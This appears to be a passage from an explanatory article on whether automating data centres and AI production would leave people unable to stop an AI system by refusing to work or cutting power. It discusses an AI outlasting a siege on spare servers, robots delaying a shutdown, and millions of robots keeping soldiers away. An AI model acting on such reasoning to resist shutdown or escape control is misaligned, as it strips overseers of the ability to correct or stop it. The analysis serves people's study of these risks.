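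Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people such a system would need. Cotra thinks millions of robots might need only thousands of people to do the remaining odd jobs. Lee thinks tens of millions of people is more realistic, because the jobs are spread around the world. If the system needs a mineral from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. He expects companies to automate 95–99% of many jobs and hire people for the rest.

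Suppose today's AI systems depend on 20 million people, in line with Cotra's guess of tens of millions. Automating 99% of the work would leave 200,000 people, and reducing that to 2,000 would require automating 99.99%. If production also grew tenfold, 99% automation would leave two million. Lee's view is therefore consistent with very rapid automation. The last fraction of a percent of the work matters most, and probably includes the least predictable tasks.

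An AI system that only wanted to outlast a strike or a siege would not need mines or chip factories, so even 2,000 is the wrong figure for a short-term threat. If 2% of the servers at a 1,000-server site failed permanently each month, the site would need 20 replacements a month, and 240 spares would last a year. Robots that could only swap whole servers would be enough to install them. The site would still need electricity and cooling, and somebody would still have to repair those systems, but far fewer people would be in a position to refuse.

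Having fewer people on site would also slow a deliberate shutdown. In the earlier escape example, the shutdown succeeded with 3.4 hours to spare. If the nearest technician were two hours' drive away, that margin would shrink to 1.4 hours. Paul Golding of the chipmaker Analog Devices said that more and more customers wanted humanoid robots to run their data centers, partly because the buildings could then be dark and hotter. Those conditions would make it harder for a person to find a circuit breaker.

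If robots could do all the work that keeps an AI system running, people could no longer stop it by refusing to work. Soldiers could still shut down a data center by disconnecting its power plant, but they would have to reach the equipment, and a system with millions of robots might be able to keep them away from it.

It may be hard to tell when this change has happened. Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's newsletter, divides the automation of AI production into three thresholds. At adequacy, machines could produce something without people, however slowly. At parity, removing the AI systems would reduce production more than removing the people would. At supremacy, removing the people would increase production. She expects AI research to pass each threshold before AI production does. Reaching adequacy would end the power of a strike, but this threshold is the easiest to miss because no company would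 hand all its work to machines barely capable of it.

An operator could test whether robots can maintain a single data center by keeping every technician out and measuring how long the machines stayed up. If that time rose from months to years, a refusal by the staff to make repairs would no longer be much of a threat, even if chip factories still employed thousands of people.
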